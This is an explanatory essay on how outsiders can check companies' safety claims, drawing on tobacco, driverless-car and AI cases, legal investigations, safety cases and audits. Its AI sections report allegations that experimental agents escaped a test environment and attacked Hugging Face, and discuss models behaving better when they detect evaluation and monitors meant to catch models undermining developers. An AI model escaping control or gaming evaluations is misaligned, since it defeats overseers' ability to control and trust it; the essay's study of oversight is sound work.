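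The deadlines for the second independent director and the first annual report, both easy to check, fell around the end of October, after the critics had finished writing. Checking the other commitments depends largely on documents that OpenAI has not released, especially the contract that gives the committee its right to approve "safety and security" decisions. Until OpenAI publishes the definition of that phrase, outsiders can't know whether the committee had the right to stop a decision such as resuming a risky test or using a new model internally.

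## What investigators with legal powers found inside companies

Investigators with legal powers can obtain documents that a company hasn't published. A subpoena orders a company or person to hand over records or testify, and discovery lets each side in a lawsuit demand relevant files from the other before trial. Completed investigations of a tobacco research body and two driverless-car companies show what this access adds to the public evidence and how much outsiders could have worked out without it.

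### The tobacco industry's research body

In December 1953, American researchers reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke onto the skin of mice caused tumours. Earlier studies had already found that heavy smoking was much more common among people with lung cancer. Most of the big cigarette makers responded on January 4, 1954, with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research), would oversee the work.

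The council looked serious from the outside, and it would have done very well in a count of money, staff or publications. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, had once led the charity that became the American Cancer Society, and a board of outside scientists reviewed grant applications. By the time the council closed in the late 1990s, it had given close to $300 million to about a thousand researchers, who published thousands of papers.

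The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006. She found that they had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking, and had used the research body to support their claim that smoking's link to disease was still an open question. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

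Most of the council's ordinary grants paid for basic research into how cancer and other diseases develop. Much of this was good science, but it did little to establish whether cigarettes caused those diseases. The council also ran "special projects", which industry lawyers chose without review by the scientific board. The lawyers wanted evidence and friendly witnesses for trials and congressional hearings.

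In an internal memo from February 1953, almost a year before the advertisement, the R.J. Reynolds chemist Claude Teague surveyed the published research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In a 1974 memo, Alexander Spears, a scientist at Lorillard, wrote that the industry had chosen its joint research for purposes such as public relations and litigation, rather than to meet specific scientific goals. A 1978 Philip Morris memo recorded a lawyer's explanation that the industry had set up the body as a "shield" and that it had sometimes acted as a "front".

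An alert outsider could have found the mismatch decades earlier. The council's annual reports listed its grants and summarised the resulting papers, so an outsider could have sorted them by topic and seen how few examined what cigarettes do to smokers. Outsiders could also have asked the scientists. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed researchers who held council grants in 1989 and found that the great majority believed smoking caused fatal diseases, which the companies funding them still disputed in public. Another clue was that the companies' position hardly changed after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. They kept calling for more research.

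Outsiders could not have learned the reason for the mismatch this way. A research body might avoid the main question because its reviewers are timid or its director favors another theory, and Little did believe that cancer was largely hereditary. Only the memos showed that lawyers were choosing projects and that people in the industry understood why.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

When Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in 2016, it cited the 1.3 million people who die on the world's roads each year. The National Transportation Safety Board accepted the general argument. In Senate testimony, it linked a large majority of US road deaths to human error and said automated vehicles could reduce these deaths significantly.

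That testimony was mainly about the death of Elaine Herzberg, 49. An Uber test car hit her on March 18, 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The public first saw a police video in which she seemed to appear suddenly out of the dark, and the police chief suggested that any driver would have struggled to avoid her.

The investigators had the car's data, and their account was very different. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the board, as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not tell that she was steadily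 crossing the road. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, or 63 feet per second. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 22.5 feet per second every second, so

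stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 63² ÷ (2 × 22.5) ≈ 88 feet

When the software first detected Herzberg, the car was about 350 feet away, four times the distance it needed to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 76 feet away. Full braking then would not quite have stopped the car, but ignoring any delay in the brakes, it would have hit her at about 16 miles per hour instead of 39.

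Uber's decisions explain why the car didn't brake. The company had programmed its software to wait a second after recognising an emergency, because false alarms were making the cars brake for no reason. It had also programmed the software not to brake hard if a crash had become unavoidable, and had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber explained that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that the two systems were not compatible at the time.

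Uber was therefore relying on the woman in the driver's seat, who was watching a video on her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate safety culture. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's driverless unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan. The unit forbade operators to use phones and had cameras in the cars that would have caught them, but managers rarely checked the recordings, which is a very simple case of policy–practice decoupling.

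After the crash, Uber told the board that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The test was easier because engineers knew which crash they had to avoid, but it suggests that Uber could have fixed the fault if it had looked for it.

Outsiders had warnings about Uber's programme as a whole, though they could not have found the one-second delay or the gap in the software. In December 2016 Uber put cars on San Francisco's streets without the state's testing permit, and somebody filmed one running a red light. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required much less. In March 2017 the news site Recode published leaked figures showing that test drivers had to take over about once a mile. Takeover rates are a poor way to compare companies, but a car that needs help that often depends heavily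 on its supervising driver.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, while Cruise was using two. Passers-by could see the empty second seat, and anyone who had read the leaked figures could tell why it mattered.

An outsider could also have asked for Uber's safety plan. NHTSA was already encouraging companies to publish safety self-assessments, and Waymo and General Motors had done so, but Uber had not. After its investigation, the board recommended that NHTSA require these assessments from anyone testing automated cars on public roads. Such a rule wouldn't have guaranteed a good plan, but it would have made it harder for a company to operate without one.

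### What Cruise left out

Cruise stated its safety rationale more bluntly than Uber did. In July 2023 the company bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers" and told readers that its cars could save lives. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over and dragged her.

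Cruise's first public statement described the human driver's collision and how hard Cruise's own car had braked. Staff wrote it before they had seen the complete video, but the company kept using the statement after they had. The video Cruise showed some reporters ended before the car started moving again. An outsider who relied on Cruise would have thought the robotaxi had done about as well as it could.

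The fullest account of what happened inside Cruise came from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise hired the firm without being directly compelled to, but it was facing inquiries from state regulators, NHTSA and the Justice Department. The lawyers reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Their report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging when Cruise met officials on October 3. Cruise's representatives planned to play the whole video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA.

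The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Executives had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the original collision. The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to deceive. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over.

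Ten months later, in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed with prosecutors to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500. An omission that begins as the confusion Crilly and colleagues call "muddling through" can still become an offence once the company puts it in a report to the government. Someone who had read only the law firm's report, which Cruise paid for, would have formed a milder view than Cruise's later admission supports.

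The three penalties total about $2.1 million, while General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. California hurt Cruise far more by suspending its driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise's chief executive resigned the next month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

In this case, outsiders could have learned within a day or two that the car had dragged the woman about 20 feet. There were witnesses, because firefighters had freed her from under the car, and a reporter shown a video that ended early could have asked for the rest. California's motor vehicle department, which could have demanded the complete recording at once, says it learned of the dragging from another agency. The crash itself was harder to predict. San Francisco's fire department had recorded robotaxis getting in its way dozens of times that year, which was good evidence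 that the cars handled unusual situations badly, but not that one would move with a person underneath.

### When a safety claim is legally deceptive

A mismatch between a company's safety rationale and its work isn't automatically illegal. The main American test comes from a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt. It presumes that safety claims are material. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so evidence gathered afterwards is no defence.

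California's case against Tesla shows how such a test works, though it was brought under the state's vehicle code. The code forbids carmakers and dealers to publish statements they know, or should know, to be untrue or misleading. In July 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of breaking this rule with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to Tesla's description of a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

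The department had to establish what a reasonable buyer would understand by these words, and whether it was true. A person had to supervise the car constantly, but someone who reads "Full Self-Driving Capability" will probably think that the car can drive itself, at least some of the time. Tesla's lawyers had told the department in letters in late 2020 that the driver had to supervise. The website PlainSite obtained those letters through a public-records request, so an outsider could compare what Tesla told its regulator with what it told its customers without internal files.

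Tesla answered that its website and manuals told drivers to stay attentive, and that the department had known about the names for years without objecting. The first defence matters more, because nearly every company has a disclaimer somewhere. But a warning in smaller print doesn't necessarily correct the impression that a product's name creates, and the administrative judge who heard the case found the marketing misleading. In December 2025 the department adopted that finding and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in California for 30 days unless it fixed the problem. Two months later, about three and a half years after the case began, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state, and dropped the suspension.

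The more specific a safety claim is, the easier it is to challenge. These invented examples show the difference.

| Claim | What an investigator would have to show |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Very hard to challenge alone, because it is too vague to be false |
| "We will spend a fifth of our budget on safety research." | That the company didn't intend to do so when it made the promise |
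| "Our cars have half as many injury crashes as human drivers." | That the company lacked good evidence when it made the claim |
| "We test every model in a sealed system that staff watch at all times." | That the system wasn't sealed, or that nobody was watching |

Deception law is also limited because it mostly protects people who buy or use a product. A company that tells legislators it must build powerful models to learn how to make them safe is trying to influence a law, and a customer choosing a chatbot may never hear the argument. If the rationale is false, it can mislead legislators or job applicants without fitting easily into a consumer protection case. The tobacco companies lost partly because they had put their rationale in newspaper advertisements addressed to smokers.

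### The open investigations of AI companies

Federal and state authorities opened several investigations of AI companies in 2026. None appears to have led to a ruling on the companies' safety claims by early December, so what follows is mostly allegation.

The FTC's inquiry began in the summer. On October 14 the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency also asked for marketing materials. Its lawyers, unlike outsiders, can use these and the incident records to compare what each company told customers about safety with what its staff knew at the time.

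On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, though the agency wouldn't give details (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic published its plan to sell shares the same day, and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. It also expected the government to keep scrutinizing it disproportionately. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

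Agencies issue subpoenas to find out whether a company did anything wrong, so receiving one isn't evidence that it did. The FTC's motives are also open to question, because its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's task force on AI, and the administration has clashed with Anthropic. If the FTC publishes documents, outsiders can judge them on their merits, but they should be careful about drawing conclusions from which company it chose to question first.

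California has gone further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, in July 2026. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on November 16. The state wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

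The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state says the company left out or removed safeguards during experiments, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack, so in this case an outsider knew before the company did, because it was the victim.

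OpenAI's assurances about testing are much like the last row of the table above. If California proves that OpenAI made them and that nobody was watching closely, it will have a stronger deception case than it could build on a general commitment to safety. OpenAI's safety rationale may also count against the company. California points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that this made the attack foreseeable.

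In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is better evidence than most of the allegations because the state attributes it to the company, and OpenAI's public reply didn't dispute it. OpenAI's spokesperson objected instead that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counts as losing control. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that breaks into a hospital database might each count once. A company that looks harder for such incidents will also find more of them.

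California got that number but little else. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has cooperated. A court can order OpenAI to produce more, so the case may eventually reveal much more than the investigation did.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, particularly to children. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida was also conducting a criminal investigation after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University.

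The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) repeats figures that the New Yorker article drew from interviews for how little computing power the Superalignment team received, so it gives outsiders no independent evidence about OpenAI's promise of 20%. The complaint also dates that promise to 2022, the year before OpenAI announced the team, and omits the words "secured to date". Much of its account of Altman's management also comes from the press.

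Some of the complaint's material comes from evidence compelled in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, not from Florida's own investigation. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, testified in that lawsuit about a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read aloud from his diary, including a 2017 entry about becoming a for-profit company: "Making the money for us sounds great and all." The entry is evidence about the company's motives, although a founder can want both money and safety. It doesn't show how much safety work OpenAI did.

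Several states jointly subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). In October, a group of state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety. The FTC has been studying chatbots since 2025, using its power to subpoena companies for market research. Such studies usually end in a public report but can take years (Claims Journal, 2025). A report on chatbots may be more useful to outsiders than the enforcement cases, because companies can settle those without releasing their files.

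### Why the files are not enough

Investigators usually start work after the harm is done. Kessler ruled 52 years after the tobacco companies' advertisement. The transport board published its report on Uber only 20 months after Herzberg's death, but it had no reason to examine Uber's safety plan before she died. Such delays are tolerable when each accident is small compared with the harm that an industry might prevent. Investigating after the harm is a poor way to check a rationale about catastrophes, and voluntary audits can at least happen before one occurs.

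Investigators also examine an unrepresentative set of companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 companies out of 100 are careless. A careless company has a 30% chance of an accident that leads to an investigation, and a careful company has a 5% chance. On average, investigators would examine 3 careless companies and 4.5 careful ones. Careless companies would make up 40% of those investigated, four times their true share, so anyone who judged the industry by its investigations would think it much worse than it is. But an investigated company would still be more likely to be careful than careless, so investigators have to establish what it did rather than infer carelessness from the accident.

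Investigators can read only the records that companies keep. Uber's car recorded what its software detected to a fraction of a second, which made the crash unusually easy to reconstruct. The tobacco case was harder, partly because Philip Morris kept deleting emails for more than two years after a court had ordered it to preserve them. Kessler fined it $2.75 million for this in 2004. She also found that the companies had routed sensitive research through lawyers to claim it was confidential legal advice. Executives at other companies have presumably learned from this, and people who expect a subpoena put less in writing, so the absence of a damaging memo is weaker evidence of good conduct now than it would have been in 1974.

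AI companies should in principle have excellent records, because computers can log everything an agent does. But the companies decide which logs to keep and for how long, and those logs show only what the agents did. An investigator still needs messages or testimony from managers to find out whether they knew a test was dangerous and ran it anyway.

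## Audits, safety cases and reports from employees

Outsiders can sometimes learn what is happening inside a company without waiting for an investigation. They can read the company's argument that its systems are safe, if it has written one and will share it. They can also rely on auditors the company lets in, or on employees who speak up, sometimes against the company's wishes.

### How a safety case works

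A safety case makes a main claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An argument divides that claim into smaller, testable claims, each of which needs evidence. The writers should also state their assumptions. In British aviation, the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 760* (2010) makes the safety case the last of seven steps, so a company writes it only after identifying the hazards and estimating how severe and how likely they are.

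UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for driverless vehicles, applies the same idea. Koopman wrote the original draft, and the safety organisation UL published the standard in 2020. The developer has to argue that its vehicle is safe enough, and the standard provides long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a specific road test. It does call for an independent assessment, and for indicators that show whether the claims still hold once the vehicles are in service.

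For the hazard that Uber overlooked in Tempe, part of a safety case might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On streets with limits up to 35 miles per hour, the car can stop for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Argument | It detects pedestrians at least 100 feet away and needs only 84 feet to stop |
| Evidence | Braking tests on a track, and 10,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians by day and night |
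| Assumptions | The road is dry, and nobody steps out from behind a parked van |
| Indicator | How often cars in service first detect a pedestrian less than 100 feet away |

At 35 miles per hour the car covers about 51.3 feet per second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes as hard as in the Uber calculation,

stopping distance = 51.3 × 0.5 + 51.3² ÷ (2 × 22.5) ≈ 25.7 + 58.5 ≈ 84 feet

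On a wet road, the car might slow by only 15 feet per second every second. It would then need 113 feet to stop, and the argument would fail. A reader who knows nothing about the software can find this flaw, because the writers had to state their assumption that the road was dry. The company could fix it by limiting the car to 30 miles per hour in the rain, which cuts the stopping distance to about 87 feet.

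Outsiders can seldom do this because companies rarely publish complete safety cases. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the framework of claims in its safety case but not most of the supporting evidence.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005.

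Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He described its findings to nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base worked on it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, were still open or poorly controlled.

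Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In the review's summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he wrote that drawing up the safety case had become a "tickbox" exercise. This was largely means–ends decoupling, since the ministry's policy called for a safety case and the ministry got one. Having an independent adviser didn't help. Haddon-Cave criticised the defence company QinetiQ, which had that role, for failing to do the job properly.

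Many of his complaints had already come up in the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the aircraft is safe. The British Military Aviation Authority's guidance, *MASSC Issue 3*, now includes a chapter on the pitfalls he described.

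### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

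A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Each safety case should cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Someone other than the writer then prepares a dissent report on the case's weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alarm in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes further controls for models that its staff or customers use.

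The guidelines avoid several of the Nimrod mistakes. The people who run the training have to defend the safety case, so they must know it exists. The dissent report gives somebody the job of arguing that the system is unsafe, which nobody did effectively for the Nimrod. The automatic pause is probably the best feature, because it works even if nobody has read the document.

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company plans to publish what it finds when it investigates serious misbehaviour by its models, but it has not promised to publish the safety cases. It could give outsiders some evidence without revealing secrets by reporting how many risks were unresolved when each run began and how often a leader used the veto. If dissent reports never change a run, the process may have become a formality.

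The assumption in a safety case most likely to fail is that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, says that models' awareness of being evaluated makes testing harder. OpenAI also tells staff in its guidelines to watch for this awareness. A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test would make almost all the evidence in its safety case look better than it should.

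### What an auditor needs

A safety case is the company's own account, however good it is. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued that developers should make claims that others can verify, and listed ten ways to support this, including third-party auditing and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Such measurement would have shown whether OpenAI was keeping its 20% promise.

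An auditor first needs access to the model, and most outside testers have had only "black-box" access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little. As an invented example, suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in ten million. An auditor who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this even once, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day would give such instructions about 100 times a day.

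With "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether its refusals were hiding dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results. A company could deceive even an auditor who has the complete model by leaving a damaging test result out of its report.

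The auditor also needs a standard to judge against. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what AI evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors check a company's claims and compare its practices with regulations and the best practice elsewhere.

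They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. Admitting this goes against the interests of several contributors, who work for organisations that test AI companies' models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

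Finally, the auditor has to be free to publish. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that OpenAI had requested a cut when it reviewed METR's post about OpenAI's testing methods. While discussing whether OpenAI had followed METR's advice to set clearer danger thresholds, the post had mentioned differences between a published paper and an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential. METR removed the reference and said that its conclusions had not changed. The edit was small, but it removed evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism, and readers know about it only because METR disclosed it.

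### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The terms that followed were quite different.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
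| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| Company's control | Can require redactions of certain sensitive findings | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

The Anthropic column is based on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms at OpenAI come from Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

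Apollo's job is to test four claims, including that OpenAI's training didn't reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors would detect a model reasoning about doing so. These claims are specific enough that evidence could show them to be false. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that the team skipped a test, and no record shows it, OpenAI can keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined, so they at least know where information is missing.

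Sydney Von Arx, a researcher and founder of the safety group Nightingale, made a related complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

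OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists three other organisations: METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is fairly generous. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an outsider shouldn't count it as an audit. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI fell short of Altman's promise but deserves some credit, since nobody forced it to admit anyone.

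OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a broken promise, where it protects only the company's reputation.

### Secrets, security and cost

Companies object that audits expose trade secrets. An experiment in August 2026 showed one way to avoid this. AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model, and Google couldn't see the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure. Both sides approved the test program, and the hardware proved that the approved program was the one running. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of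 Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

This prevents a company from preparing for the questions and an auditor from leaking the model. But the test was a black-box test of a small model, and it couldn't show how Google makes decisions. Finding that out requires reading documents and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers do this under confidentiality agreements.

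Security is a more serious concern, because each person with access gives a thief another possible way to reach the model. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's own machines, so that the model never leaves the building. Adding six people to a company with thousands of employees also increases the risk only slightly.

Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest companies. Anthropic and its partner, the consulting firm Accenture, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share is $200 million a year, about 0.5% of the $40 billion a year it has been spending on compute. A much smaller developer would find the same audits harder to afford.

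### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A company that pays its auditor can replace one who reports bad news. The best evidence that this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the usual arrangement systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much payment alone mattered.

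Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is nevertheless paying Accenture as an evaluator, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. In December 2025 the two companies also set up a business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. An evaluation that frightened those clients would hurt both firms, which gives Accenture another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

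The Health Effects Institute is a model for pooled funding. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the carmakers set it up in 1980 to study how vehicle exhaust affects people's health, with each side paying about half of its core budget. The sponsors can suggest topics, but a committee of independent scientists chooses the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing or supervising the studies, reviews the results. The institute publishes every completed study, whatever the findings.

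The institute's hardest test was the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. They reported in 1993 that, after adjusting for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. When the EPA used this result to justify strict new limits on fine particles, industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

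The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to do the study, which carmakers helped to pay for. The team compared samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files, then repeated the calculations. It also tried other statistical methods and added factors that the Harvard researchers had left out. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28% instead of 26%. The link between pollution and death held in most of the alternative analyses, so the study strengthened the case for regulating exhaust.

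The institute's work has also disappointed the other side. In 2002, researchers it had funded found that a setting in their statistics software had exaggerated the effect of daily particle pollution on deaths. Correcting the error reduced their main estimate by a third to a half, depending on the method.

The Health Effects Institute has sponsors with opposing interests, unlike the Council for Tobacco Research. It also showed that outsiders can check confidential data without releasing it, which is most of what AI companies say they need.

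Copying it for AI would be difficult. The EPA could already regulate exhaust, so carmakers benefited from evidence that both sides would accept. AI companies have less reason to pay for such evidence where no regulator can act on it. The reanalysis also took about three years, and a frontier AI company releases several generations of models in that time.

### Audits that the law requires

Driverless-car companies have mostly chosen their own outside reviewers. Waymo, for example, chose the auditor that found its remote assistance consistent with industry practice. The audit is useful, but Waymo runs so much of the American industry that its own practice largely sets the standard the audit used.

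European rules are stricter. Under a 2020 United Nations regulation, a carmaker seeking approval for a system that keeps a car in its lane without constant supervision must first let the authority, or a testing firm the authority has designated, audit how it manages safety. The carmaker usually pays that firm. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary American programme in which an independent assessor would review each applicant's safety case and safety management.

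Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. The requirement will make it harder for developers to avoid scrutiny by not inviting outside reviewers. How much the audits reveal will depend on what auditors can see and whether they judge the quality of a developer's safety framework or only whether the developer followed it.

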